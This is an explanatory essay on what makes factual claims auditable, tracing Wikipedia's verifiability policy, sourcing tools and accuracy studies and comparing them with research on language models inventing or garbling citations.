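# Making AI Factual Claims Auditable: What Wikipedia's Verifiability Mechanisms Show

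## What makes a factual claim auditable

A factual claim is auditable when someone other than its author can find its source, check whether the source supports it, and trace and correct an error. Auditability is different from truth. A correct date with no source is unauditable, but a wrong date with a precise footnote is auditable, and a careful reader has a fair chance of catching the error.

Wikipedia depends on auditability more than most reference works do, because almost anyone can edit it and a reader usually cannot tell what the writer of a sentence knows about the subject. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, present a similar difficulty because they produce fluent factual prose with no accountable author. Developers also train these models on Wikipedia and build systems that look up answers in it, so AI systems can repeat Wikipedia's errors. Some of the remedies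 developers have tried, especially footnotes, resemble Wikipedia's.

### The verifiability policy

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, readers must be able to check everything in an article, including lists and captions, against a published, reliable source. The policy requires an inline citation, a reference attached to the statement itself, for quotations, contentious material about living people, and anything that an editor has challenged or is likely to challenge.

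The burden of proof lies with the editor who adds or restores a statement. That editor meets it by citing a source that directly supports the statement, meaning that the source contains the information explicitly. Anyone else may delete an unsourced statement without showing that it is false. Once an editor has supplied a source in good faith, anyone who wants to remove the statement has to name a specific problem, such as the source being unreliable or not supporting the text.

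Wikipedia began without this rule. In *The convergence of notability and verifiability on Wikipedia*, an editor active since about 2003 recalls that early contributors treated the site as a place to draft material for Nupedia, a more formal encyclopedia project that would check facts and add citations before anything counted as finished. Contributors mostly discussed sources when someone asked for one. By August 2003, editors on Wikipedia's verifiability talk page were arguing about how extensive citations should be (*Verifiability/Archive 1*). One pointed to the hundreds of footnotes in legal papers and doubted that readers would welcome the same on Wikipedia.

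The editor recalls that two pressures then made the practice stricter. Proponents of unorthodox physics theories began writing them up, and the physicists among the volunteers responded by admitting only theories that already appeared in the physics literature. Around 2004 and 2005, newspapers also began to ask whether anyone should rely on an encyclopedia written by people without verified credentials, and footnotes at least partly answered that concern. This account is one participant's memory, and the editor invites corrections.

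For years the policy carried the slogan "The threshold for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth" (quoted in *Verifiability and Truth*, a post on The Wikipedian, a blog about the site). The slogan later moved to a footnote, but editors still may not add a fact without a published source, even if they are certain of it. This rule helps settle disputes. When two strangers disagree about what is true, neither can appeal to rank, and the argument may never end. But they and any reader can check whether a particular book contains a particular statement.

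The drawback is that Wikipedia repeats reliable sources' mistakes, with citations, and leaves out truths that nobody has published. The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse complained in 2012 that editors had rejected accurate corrections to the article on the Haymarket affair of 1886. Popular music has a milder version of this problem. The editor who recalled the Nupedia years knew of only one book on noise music, so there was little to cite for musicians whom everyone in the genre knew.

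### The Seigenthaler biography

Wikipedia's verifiability rule had little effect where nobody was checking, as with the page about John Seigenthaler, a retired newspaper editor who had once worked for Robert Kennedy. On 26 May 2005 an unregistered editor added a few lines, without citing a source, stating that Seigenthaler had briefly come under suspicion in the assassinations of both John and Robert Kennedy. Three days later someone corrected a spelling mistake but left the rest unchanged.

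The Signpost's *Retired journalist complains about false biography* (2005), a report in Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes what followed. Very few articles linked to the page, and the text stood until 23 September, when another editor replaced it with a biography copied from the website of an organisation Seigenthaler had founded. Seigenthaler could not find out who had written the original, because the network address led to the internet provider BellSouth, which would not name its customer without a subpoena. Meanwhile, sites that republish Wikipedia, including Answers.com and Reference.com, had spread the story. In December a manager at a Nashville delivery company admitted that he had written the false biography as a joke for a colleague.

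Wikipedia then stopped unregistered users from creating articles in English, and editors adopted a separate policy for biographies of living people that set stricter requirements for references. Editors had been discussing verifiability for two years by then, but this had not helped Seigenthaler, because the right to demand a source only helps when someone uses it. The clean-up also reduced transparency, because an administrator removed the false versions from the public record. Seigenthaler himself later objected to this.

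### How a wiki page and a model's answer come about

Each time an editor saves a change to a Wikipedia article, the software stores the new version, called a revision, and keeps the old ones. A public history lists the revisions in order, and anyone can compare two of them. An editor who dislikes a change can restore the earlier text, which Wikipedians call a revert. Editors argue about content on a talk page attached to the article.

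Most edits appear immediately, so most checking happens afterwards. Volunteers called patrollers review new pages and recent edits, and bots undo obvious vandalism and do repetitive chores. *Adding evidence of the effects of treatments into relevant Wikipedia pages*, a paper on a randomised trial, also mentions edit filters, watchlists that alert editors to changes on pages they follow, and administrators who can lock pages and block accounts.

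The amount of attention articles get from editors varies enormously, and the Seigenthaler page got little. In *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues (2014) counted an average of 263 edits by 143 editors for each drug article in the German edition, but individual articles had anywhere from one edit to 2,066.

A language model is a program with a very large number of numerical settings, called parameters, which developers adjust by training it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. After training, the model can answer a question from its parameters alone, without consulting any document, and the answer carries no record of which training texts shaped it. The same process can produce a correct date or a wrong one in equally confident prose, and researchers call this kind of error hallucination. A fabricated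 claim is a statement of fact that a model produced without any basis in evidence, whether or not it comes with a citation. A fabricated reference is a citation to a work or page that does not exist.

Developers can instead use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model searches for documents and writes its answer with them in its input. The model can then cite those documents, but it may still write a sentence from what its parameters encode from training and cite a retrieved page that did not influence the sentence.

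### Six tests

A claim with a citation can pass or fail on six counts:

1. Existence: the source exists.
2. Access: a reader can open it.
3. Support: it contains what the claim asserts.
4. Reliability: it deserves trust on this subject.
5. Use: the author actually relied on it.
6. Correction: someone who finds an error can trace it and put it right.

An invented example is the sentence "The lighthouse at Harrow Point changed to electric light in 1911", with a footnote to page 88 of an invented book, E. Marsh's *Lights of the Northern Coast* (1974).

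A library catalogue settles existence. If no such book turns up anywhere, the reference is a fabrication, though the date may still be right.

Suppose the book is real but out of print, with copies in only two libraries. Nearly every reader will trust the footnote without checking it. Wikipedia editors can still cite the book, because under the verifiability policy they should not reject reliable sources for being expensive or hard to access.

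Someone finally reads page 88 and learns that the harbour board ordered an electric lamp in 1911 and that the keeper first lit it in 1913. The book is real and covers the subject, but the page doesn't support the sentence that cites it. A catalogue search can show that a book doesn't exist, but a reader has to check the page to find this error.

The book's reliability depends on how Marsh worked. It is a good source if he went through the harbour board's minutes, but the policy would generally exclude it if he printed it himself from local hearsay. The date in a newer book may have come from Wikipedia, which would make the citation circular.

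The person who wrote the sentence may have remembered the date from a tourist leaflet and then looked for a book to cite. Wikipedia allows this. *Citation Needed* (Redi, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) summarises earlier research in which editors added citations mainly to protect statements from removal, often relatively late in an article's life. The writer's real source hardly matters to a reader who only wants to check the date. It matters more with a model, because people tend to read its citations as an account of where the answer came from. If the model produced 1911 from its parameters and attached Marsh afterwards, reading Marsh will not explain the mistake or help anyone predict the model's other errors.

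A Wikipedia reader can find the revision that introduced the wrong date, 1911, check what else the same editor added, and change it to 1913. The next visitor sees the new date, although copies on other sites may not change. A chatbot user can object and may get a different date, but the objection doesn't change the model's parameters, so the next person to ask may well get 1911 again.

Nothing here settles when the lamp first burned. Marsh may have misread the minutes, and a flawless citation would then pass his mistake along.

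### How accurate Wikipedia is

The accuracy of Wikipedia's statements therefore needs separate study. The best-known attempt appeared within days of the Seigenthaler confession. The journal *Nature* sent specialists pairs of entries on science, one from Wikipedia and one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, without telling them which was which. It received 42 usable reviews out of 50 sent out. The specialists found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misinterpretations of important concepts. In all, they counted 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about four per Wikipedia entry and three per *Britannica* entry.

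*Fatally Flawed* (2006), Encyclopædia Britannica's reply, called on Nature to retract the study in full. Britannica said that one reviewer had received only the 350-word introduction to its 6,000-word article on lipids, and had then marked it down for omissions. Another had judged a patchwork of two Britannica articles joined by text that the journal's staff had apparently written. Britannica also objected that Nature had not checked its reviewers' assertions, and that a third more errors in Wikipedia was hardly "close". Nature stood by the study and replied that only eight of the 285 inaccuracies were serious, four in each encyclopedia.

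The complaint about excerpts is strong for omissions but weaker for errors of fact, which a reviewer can spot in a text of any length. The even split on serious errors is weak evidence that the true rates are equal, because there were only eight such errors in all. An encyclopedia with twice its rival's true rate would still show no more of them than the rival about one time in four. The comparison also covers only science and dates from before citing sources was fully established on Wikipedia, so Wikipedia's respectable result is poor evidence that footnotes improve accuracy.

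Later studies measured narrower topics more carefully, including health. *Situating Wikipedia as a health information resource in various contexts* (Smith, 2020) describes Wikipedia's health pages as the most visited source of health information on the internet. Kräenbring and colleagues drew 100 drugs at random from a medical school's list of 300 and compared the German Wikipedia's coverage of them with only the information that two German pharmacology textbooks shared. Wikipedia was 99.7% accurate and 83.8% complete. It was least complete on how the body absorbs and clears a drug, where it had 68% of the textbook material. A similar check of 50 drugs in the English edition found it 93.1% complete.

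The accuracy figure is impressive, but a false statement that appeared in Wikipedia and in neither textbook would not have lowered it. Agreement with textbooks is also a weak test of whether a page is up to date. A 2014 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* examined Wikipedia's pages on 22 prescription drugs after new US safety warnings. Editors had updated 41% of the pages within two weeks, but 36% still lacked the warning more than a year later. An older comparison by Clauson and colleagues, which Kräenbring and colleagues discuss, found that Wikipedia contained answers to 40% of a set of drug questions, against 82.5% for a professional database. Wikipedia's style guide discourages detailed dosage information, which explains part of that gap.

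Wikipedia has done worse on history. A 2008 paper in *Reference Services Review* compared nine historical entries, a very small sample, with the equivalent entries in established reference works. It put Wikipedia's accuracy at 80%, against 95 to 96% for the others.

The most recent large measurement, *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025), looks for places where Wikipedia contradicts itself instead of comparing it with an outside standard. The study drew 700 atomic claims, or single checkable facts, at random from the English edition of November 2024. A system combining a language model with a search tool flagged 44 as possibly in conflict with something elsewhere in the encyclopedia, and people confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). In one typical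 case, a table dated the creation of a French nobleman's title 23 years too early, to about the time of his birth. The rate was roughly three times as high in history articles as in mathematics articles.

Semnani and colleagues call 3.3% a lower bound on contradictions because the system can miss some. The error rate may differ, because the sampled fact may be the correct half of a contradictory pair, and two articles that agree may both be wrong. The contradictions also affect AI research. In FEVEROUS, a dataset that researchers use to test automatic fact-checking against Wikipedia, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported conflict with another passage in the encyclopedia.

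### What studies of the mechanisms measure

None of these comparisons shows which of Wikipedia's mechanisms led to the good or bad results. Studies of the mechanisms themselves seldom check facts, because expert review is slow and revision histories are free to download. In *Timely Quality Problem Resolution in Peer-Production Systems*, Mindel, Aaltonen and colleagues list more than two dozen studies of content quality and the measure each one used. A few asked experts or librarians to judge articles. Many more relied on proxies: the share of a contributor's text that survives in the current version, the time before someone reverts a bad edit, the warning tags on a page, or the grades that volunteers give to articles.

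Some of these proxies are decent. One study in the table compared volunteers' grades for medical articles with expert evaluations and found the grades relatively reliable. But a proxy can also miss serious errors. The false Seigenthaler biography would score well on text survival, since nearly every word lasted almost four months and nobody reverted it. A count of references doesn't measure what the sources contain. Average repair times cover only the damage that somebody repaired, so they leave out falsehoods that no one has noticed.

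## Wikipedia's rules on citing sources

Wikipedia's verifiability policy leaves editors to judge which statements others are likely to challenge. Wikipedia's "likely to be challenged" essay, an unofficial commentary on the policy, defines "likely" as a better than even chance. An editor who adds the length of a bridge, for example, has to guess whether someone else will dispute it. Anyone who does may delete the sentence or leave it in place with a "citation needed" tag, a visible request for a source. The policy asks editors to delete unsourced contentious claims about living people immediately rather than tag them.

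Redi and colleagues counted more than 350,000 English articles with at least one such tag in February 2019. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number had passed 550,000 by September 2025. A tag means that somebody read the sentence and objected, and an untagged sentence may also lack a source, so this growth doesn't show that sourcing got worse.

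Some articles have no footnotes. Zagovora, Ulloa and colleagues (2022), in *I updated the &lt;ref&gt;*, traced the history of more than 55 million footnotes in English Wikipedia up to June 2019. They found at least one footnote in 77% of articles. Almost 1.4 million articles had none, although some of those may list books at the end. Only 7% of the footnotes included a standard code for a book or paper, such as an ISBN or a DOI, which makes it easy to confirm that the work exists. A source can also have many footnotes without wide agreement that it is good. One editor cited the same paper on Australian estuaries in 53 articles, and years later another editor removed 27 of those footnotes.

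### Deciding which statements need a source

Redi and colleagues studied why editors ask for citations. They first collected more than 200,000 of the notes that editors can attach to a "citation needed" tag, but these were little help because people used the field for dead links, dates and vague remarks. The team then condensed the citation guidance of the English, French and Italian editions into 28 rules. Finally, they removed the footnotes from sentences in featured articles, which volunteers have judged the best on the site, and asked 36 editors which sentences needed a source and why.

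The resulting taxonomy has eight reasons to require a citation:

- a quotation or close paraphrase
- statistics
- a surprising or controversial claim
- somebody's opinion
- a detail of someone's private life
- a technical or scientific claim
- a historical or general fact that is not common knowledge
- anything else, which the editor has to explain

It also lists five reasons not to require a citation. The statement may be common knowledge, or it may be in an article's opening summary and have its source further down. It may describe the plot of the book or film that the article is about, or repeat something with a citation nearby. The fifth reason is again "other".

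Thirty-five editors applied these categories to a new set of sentences. Historical facts, direct quotations and scientific claims accounted for about 80% of the sentences they thought needed a source. Paid crowdworkers who saw only the sentence largely agreed with the editors about why it needed one. Many disagreements were over sentences that fit two categories, such as a quotation about a historical event.

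Because of the exceptions, even very good articles have many sentences without a footnote. Baigutanova and colleagues measured this in the featured articles of ten large language editions. In nine editions, the typical article had citations on 40% to 57% of its sentences. In the German edition the figure was 23%, and German articles often list their sources at the end without tying them to particular sentences.

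Redi and colleagues also trained a program to spot sentences that need a citation. The positive examples were sentences with footnotes in featured articles, and the negative ones came from paragraphs with no footnotes. The program scored 0.90 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Individual editors scored 0.77 on sentences from the same kind of article. They did very well on sentences that had a footnote but much worse on those that didn't.

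The program did far worse in a later test. In 2026, Baigutanova and colleagues ran it on English sentences from featured articles, this time counting every sentence without a footnote as a negative example. It was right 59% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The easier negative examples in 2019 probably explain much of the gap. The newer test is also flawed, because one footnote at the end of a passage often covers several sentences, and the test treats the earlier ones as needing no source.

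Their replacement is a small language model trained on 100,000 sentences in five languages. It reads the sentence, its two neighbours and the section title, and it was right 68% of the time across ten languages. It had to be small because Wikipedia receives about six edits a second and the system runs on ordinary processors, with half a second allowed for each answer. It did better than four larger open-weight models from 2024 that had no special training for the task, but those models are too old for the comparison to be good evidence about current ones. The system is now in use, initially to help outside organisations judge how well an article cites its claims when they reuse Wikipedia's text.

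### The list of source ratings

A footnote satisfies the policy only if the source is reliable, and editors used to argue repeatedly about the same newspapers and websites. Since 2018, English Wikipedia has summarized those arguments in its perennial sources list (*Reliable sources/Perennial sources*). The list covers only sources that editors have discussed repeatedly, so readers can't infer anything about a source from its absence.

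The list has five ratings: generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated and blacklisted. The first three depend on context, so a generally unreliable website may still be acceptable for some purposes. Deprecation is close to a ban. An editor proposes it by opening a request for comment, which is a formal community discussion, on the noticeboard for reliable sources. Others then judge whether there is a consensus.

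Software enforces the two lowest source ratings, deprecated and blacklisted. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, a registered user who cites a deprecated source may see a warning, and if an unregistered user makes the same edit, the system may automatically undo it. Blacklisting is stricter and mainly targets spam. The software refuses to save an edit that contains a blacklisted link, according to the same page.

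### Reference need and reference risk

Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, turned the two halves of the rule, having a source and having a decent one, into numbers. Reference need (RN) is the share of citation-needing sentences that have no citation:

RN = 1 − (citation-needing sentences with a citation ÷ all citation-needing sentences)

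The 2019 program decides which sentences need one. Reference risk (RR) covers the quality of the sources:

RR = sentences that point to a risky source ÷ all citations in the article

"Risky" here means deprecated or blacklisted.

Suppose an article on the invented Harrow Point lighthouse has 20 sentences. The program marks eight of them as needing a citation, and six of those have one, so RN is 1 − 6/8, or 25%. One of the article's ten citations is to a deprecated website, so RR is 1/10, or 10%. An editor could reduce RN to zero by citing irrelevant books in the other two marked sentences. One sentence dates the electric light to 1911 but cites a page that gives 1913. It would still count in the article's favour on both measures.

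The team scored every human edit from 2010 to 2020 in two sets of English articles, 20,000 chosen at random and the 10,000 with the most views. The share of sentences that needed a citation but lacked one fell by about 20 percentage points in both sets, and by 2020 more than 60% of the sentences that needed a citation had one. The share of citations to unreliable sources stayed below 1% throughout.

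The fall in RN is probably real, despite the program's modest accuracy. The same program scored every year, so a constant bias would distort the level more than the trend. The low RR is less reassuring. Only 54 domains counted as risky at the time of the study, so bad websites that nobody had discussed counted as safe, as did every source rated "generally unreliable". Baigutanova and colleagues call their RR figure a lower bound.

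The odds that an article's RR improved over the decade were 9.6 times as high for the most-viewed articles as for the random ones, and the odds that its RN improved were 2.7 times as high. The RR ratio overstates the most-viewed articles' advantage, because the team counted articles that never cited a risky source as not improved, even though they had no room to improve.

The two measures also diverge by subject. Mathematics and physics articles rarely cite risky sources but leave many sentences without citations, perhaps because equations partly serve the same purpose. Biographies cite sources for most claims that need them, but they are among the articles most likely to cite a risky source, despite the special rules for living people.

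### What happened after editors listed a source

If the list works, editors should remove references to a source faster once it has a bad rating. Baigutanova and colleagues compared references to deprecated and blacklisted domains in the year before and the year after each domain joined the list. The median time before editors removed such a reference fell from about 146 days to 45. The share of articles that cited at least one of the 54 risky domains fell from 0.95% before the list existed to 0.17% in March 2022.

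The same team checked lists of unreliable websites compiled outside Wikipedia. The largest had 791 domains, and the share of articles citing any of them stayed at 0.65%. Editors had evidently not removed citations to unreliable websites in general, which makes it more plausible that the perennial list caused the fall.

It doesn't settle the matter, though. Editors list a source when disputes about it peak, and those disputes attract people who want it removed. These people might have removed the references just as quickly without the list. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of publishing a rating from the effect of the warnings, automatic reverts and blocked links that enforce it. And on the most-viewed articles, RR had begun to fall in 2016, two years before the list.

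The measure of lifespan also leaves out references that are still in place, because it requires a removal date. The main result excludes the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun*, two British tabloids whose status editors had repeatedly debated and whose references tended to last much longer. A convincing test would need a comparison group, such as sources that editors had debated just as fiercely but had not yet listed.

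D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, asked whether editors' behaviour alone reveals which sources are reliable. For each web domain, they computed 52 statistics from the edit histories of articles on climate change, COVID-19, biology, history and media. They then trained a program to predict the domain's rating on the English list from these statistics, without giving it the text of the sources or the articles.

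One of the best predictors of reliability was the share of time a domain stayed in articles after someone first added it, which tended to be larger for reliable domains. Another strong predictor was who removed the domain, because registered editors made a larger share of the removals when the source was unreliable. In English articles on climate change, the program identified 83% of the unreliable domains.

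Persistence can be a misleading sign of reliability. The program classed ResearchGate, a site where academics post their papers, as reliable because its links last. The site is on the list as unreliable because anyone can upload a document there without review. Both judgements have some merit, since editors may well be using the site for free copies of peer-reviewed papers that are otherwise behind a paywall. Persistence also depends on the article's subject. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the program gave a low score to Science-Based Medicine, which is on the list as generally reliable, because editors of biology articles treated it much as they treated unreliable sites.

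The prediction is also partly circular. Editors who follow the list remove the sources it rates poorly, so a source's short life after 2018 is partly a result of the rating that the program is meant to predict. D'Ignazi and colleagues repeated the exercise using only edits from before July 2018. With the same amount of data, the program's predictions were noticeably worse, though still useful. They take the difference as some evidence that the list changed editors' behaviour, but it might also have arisen because the ratings date from March 2023 and older edits are a weaker guide to later opinions.

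### Asking newcomers for a source

The best causal evidence on any of these rules comes from Reference Check, a prompt that the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, built into the site's visual editor. The prompt asks for a reference when someone with 100 edits or fewer, or without an account, tries to publish more than 50 characters of new text without one. The person can add a source, or decline and pick a reason.

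*Reference Check AB Test Analysis* (Neisler, 2024) reports the first test, which ran on 11 language editions from February to April 2024. The Wikimedia Foundation randomly assigned half of the users to a group with the prompt and half to a group without it. The Foundation's *Run a controlled experiment to evaluate impact of Reference Check at en.wiki* covers a second test, on English Wikipedia alone, in November and December 2025.

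| Outcome | Edits compared | 2024, 11 editions | 2025, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-content edits that had a new reference and that nobody reverted within 48 hours | All published edits, by assigned group | 19% → 42.4% | 56.3% → 68.3% |
| New-content edits that someone reverted within 48 hours | Prompt shown, against eligible edits without it | 25.6% → 23.4% | Desktop 24.5% → 22.1%; mobile 43.6% → 33.3% |
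| Edits that people went on to publish after clicking to do so | Prompt shown, against control group | Down 6.4 points (desktop 2.3, mobile 13.5) | Desktop 94.0% → 87.6%; mobile 74.1% → 69.4% |

The first row is the most trustworthy because it compares everyone in one random group with everyone in the other, whether or not the prompt appeared. But its percentages are shares of published edits, and some people gave up when the prompt asked them for a source. In 2024 the group with the prompt published 10,072 new-content edits and the other group published 10,875. The number with a reference that survived was still about twice as high in the group with the prompt (4,275 compared with 2,061), so people giving up can explain only a little of the rise.

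The two tests started from very different levels, and the Foundation's analysts note that the tests also differed in how data was collected. The 12-point gain on English Wikipedia may be smaller partly because newcomers there already cited sources more often.

The difference is larger when the comparison includes only edits that triggered the prompt and edits that would have triggered it. On mobile devices in 2025, the share of these edits with a new reference was 48.9% when the prompt appeared and 2.8% when it didn't, about 17 times as high. By assigned group, the mobile figures were 47.8% and 22.0%. The ratio is larger in the narrower comparison mostly because an edit qualifies for the prompt only if it has no reference when the person clicks to publish. That comparison describes what the prompt does when it appears, but it exaggerates the effect on newcomers' edits as a whole.

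The evidence on reverts is weaker. In the 2024 figures, the overall revert rate was lower with the prompt, even though it was higher both for edits with a reference (14.8% against 9.6%) and for edits without one (29.1% against 26.7%). This can happen because editors revert edits with references much less often, and the prompt moved many edits into that category. People who added a source only when asked were presumably less careful, on average, than those who did so unprompted. Results also varied by language, and on Vietnamese Wikipedia the revert rate rose by 5.2 points.

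Abandoned edits also make a fall in reverts harder to interpret. If the people who gave up would have made poor edits, reverts would fall even if the prompt improved nobody's work. Under the Foundation's most cautious statistical model, the fall in reverts in the 2025 test could have been due to chance.

In 2024, among edits that qualified for the prompt, 6,321 survived in the group with it and 6,758 in the group without. If people in both groups started about the same number of edits, the prompt added many more references but lost Wikipedia roughly 6% of newcomers' acceptable contributions of this kind. The 2024 figures on abandoned edits are rough, because Neisler had to compare edits that triggered the prompt with all edits in the control group, including those that added no new text. People chose a reason for declining to give a source in 52% of the edits where the prompt appeared, and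 in 13% of edits the reason was that the fact was common knowledge.

After the second test, the Foundation decided to turn the prompt on by default for newcomers on English Wikipedia. Neither test measured whether the new sources supported the text, so a false sentence with an irrelevant footnote counted as a success if it lasted two days. The footnote may even have helped it last, since a hurried reviewer is less likely to remove something that looks properly sourced.

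### Learning from experienced editors

Prompts can teach editors the rule, and working alongside experienced editors may too. Baigutanova and colleagues defined novices as the quarter of editors with the fewest past edits. They matched edits by novices who had at least once worked on the same article on the same day as someone from the most experienced quarter with edits by novices who never had. The matched edits were similar in size, topic and article score, and the novices who made them had similar numbers of past edits.

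On the random articles, novices in both groups tended to raise RN, by an average of 1.2 points for those who had edited alongside an experienced editor and 2.5 points for the others. Those who had worked with an experienced editor also added fewer risky sources. On the most-viewed articles, the difference in RN shrank to 0.2 points, and the advantage on risky sources disappeared.

Baigutanova and colleagues suggest pairing novices with experienced editors based on this result, but it is limited evidence that pairing would help. Two people can edit an article on the same day without speaking, and the novice may not notice the other editor. Novices who edit alongside experienced editors may also be more committed, and matching on the number of past edits only partly accounts for that. A randomized experiment would show whether pairing helps, as one did for Reference Check.

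### What smaller editions lack

Most of these mechanisms belong to English Wikipedia and a few other large editions. D'Ignazi and colleagues found source lists in only 12 other languages, out of more than 300 editions, all much shorter than the English list. A website that English editors have deprecated can therefore remain in use in other editions. Adopting all the English ratings is not an obvious fix, because the communities that keep lists disagree about some of the same sources.

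Automated help is also weakest in the Wikipedia editions with the fewest editors. D'Ignazi and colleagues' program beat random guessing on climate change articles in all seven of the largest editions they studied, but in only 44% of the small editions. When they trained it on English alone and applied it to small editions, it did worse than guessing in more than 70% of cases. Training it on all the languages together, with adjustments for the size of each edition, raised the share of small editions where it beat guessing to more than 65%.

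The programs that look for missing citations learn from featured articles, and small editions may have few of these. Even Japanese Wikipedia, one of the largest editions, had only 92 in the data that Baigutanova and colleagues used in 2026, compared with 6,508 in English. Their model has not been tested outside the ten biggest communities. Reference Check ran on the Afrikaans, Swahili and Yoruba editions in 2024, but newcomers there made too few edits during the test for Neisler to report separate results.

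## Invented references and retrieved sources in model answers

Newcomers who add a source to Wikipedia because a prompt asks for one may choose badly, but they normally have a real book or web page in front of them. A language model working from its parameters alone has no source to look at, and it can write a reference to a work that does not exist, with plausible authors, journal and page numbers.

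### How a model invents a reference

Suppose someone switches off search and asks a model for a study of how lighthouses changed to electric light. The model writes the reference piece by piece, each likely to follow the pieces before it. It might start with a surname common among maritime historians, add a title typical of their papers and a journal that publishes them, and finish with a year and a DOI. The model never looks the paper up, and every piece can be plausible even if no paper combines them.

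Models usually cite famous papers correctly, because their training text repeats the same authors, title and year together so often that one continuation is far more likely than any other. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of the citations that models produce, found that well-known titles kept recurring across repeated requests, such as the paper on U-Net, a network for analysing images, while invented titles varied more. The models did worst on recent papers. About 28% of the citations dated 2000 were invented, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, a year that the models' training data barely covered, if at all.

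Invented references can also be more common on obscure subjects. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

A model could instead reply that it doesn't know of a suitable paper. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others made up. The models declined to answer more often when the work was made up. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to give a guess some chance of being right. Benchmarks that don't penalize wrong answers also give developers a reason to build models that guess, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), a company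 that compares models.

### Wrong details about real papers

Some bad references are based on a real work. A feature in *Nature* (2026) describes a citation that alarmed the researcher Guillaume Cabanac. Its title resembled that of a preprint (a paper released before peer review) that he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. The citation listed the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint.

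If a reference has the right title but the wrong authors, a reader can find the paper in seconds by searching for the title, then check what it contains. A reader searching for a work that doesn't exist has to decide when to stop looking, because a real paper in a small journal may also fail to turn up in a search.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of error. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it without web search. The models dated from March 2023 to May 2026. A program searched four bibliographic indexes for every title, and the researchers reviewed possible matches by hand. The 24,518 responses divided as follows:

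- 55.4% had a title that matched no paper.
- 12.0% had a real title, but no identifier that led to the paper.
- 30.9% had a real title and an identifier that worked.
- 1.7% declined to give a reference.

Even among the references with working identifiers, fewer than half had the correct journal, year and authors, so 14.9% of all responses were free of error. The journal and year were nearly always right. The usual mistake was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors, perhaps because other papers so often list only the first author and "et al."

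Models that name real papers equally often can differ widely in how accurately they describe them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both named a real paper with a working identifier in about 77% of responses, but Opus 4.6 got everything right in 54.6% of its responses, the best result of any model, and Sonnet 4.5 in only 19.9%.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest invention rate, 10.2% of all requests, but it declined 52.1% of them. When it answered, 21.3% of its references were invented. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever declined, and its invention rate was 13.0%. Opus 4.8 therefore gave users only slightly fewer invented references than Sonnet 4.5, despite declining about half the requests.

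The overall figure of 55.4% is a poor guide to what a typical user would see, because it pools flagship models with very small ones such as Ministral 3B, which invented 98.4% of its references. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. The passages were also unusual. In 50 of the 69, the missing reference was itself an invention that had appeared in print, so there may be no real paper that fits the gap exactly. The titles the models gave bore little resemblance to the printed ones, which suggests that each model made up its own rather than repeating the earlier inventions.

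Some newer models do better on tests of recall. On AA-Omniscience, an Artificial Analysis test that measures factual knowledge but not references, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and the next best model is at 11%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, so a model can score well by often admitting it doesn't know.

### Invented references in published papers

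People who use models to write papers can catch invented references before publication, so we can't tell from tests of models alone how many are published. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for them among 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

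The team searched for each title in a large index of scholarly works and found 95.1% of them. A small language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, and the software tried again to extract the remaining titles. That left 1.54% of references without a match, which the team looked up in Google Scholar.

Some references still had no match because the databases lacked a real work or the software had garbled a title. Sorting them one by one would have been unreliable. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), an automatic check of citations from four models left between 36% and 61% unresolved under almost every condition. A manual check of 35 of these found that 16 were invented and 4 were real, but could not settle the other 15.

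Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating a total instead. The unmatched share had been fairly steady until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so they treated that level as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess:

estimated invented share = unmatched share − unmatched share expected from the period before ChatGPT

By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. That came to about 12,700 invented references that month. The team's estimate of 146,932 for all of 2025 assumes that the trend continued to December. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where the team examined only a random tenth of recent papers.

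The method can both undercount and overcount invented references. A reference passed if its title matched a real paper, so the count missed real papers cited with false authors or journals. The team also accepted a work as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented work could pass once other authors had copied the reference. Anything besides invention that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. Models are still the most likely cause of most of the rise, because invented references were more common in the arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). Most of the affected papers had only a small share of unmatched references, which suggests that authors accepted a model's suggestions without checking them all.

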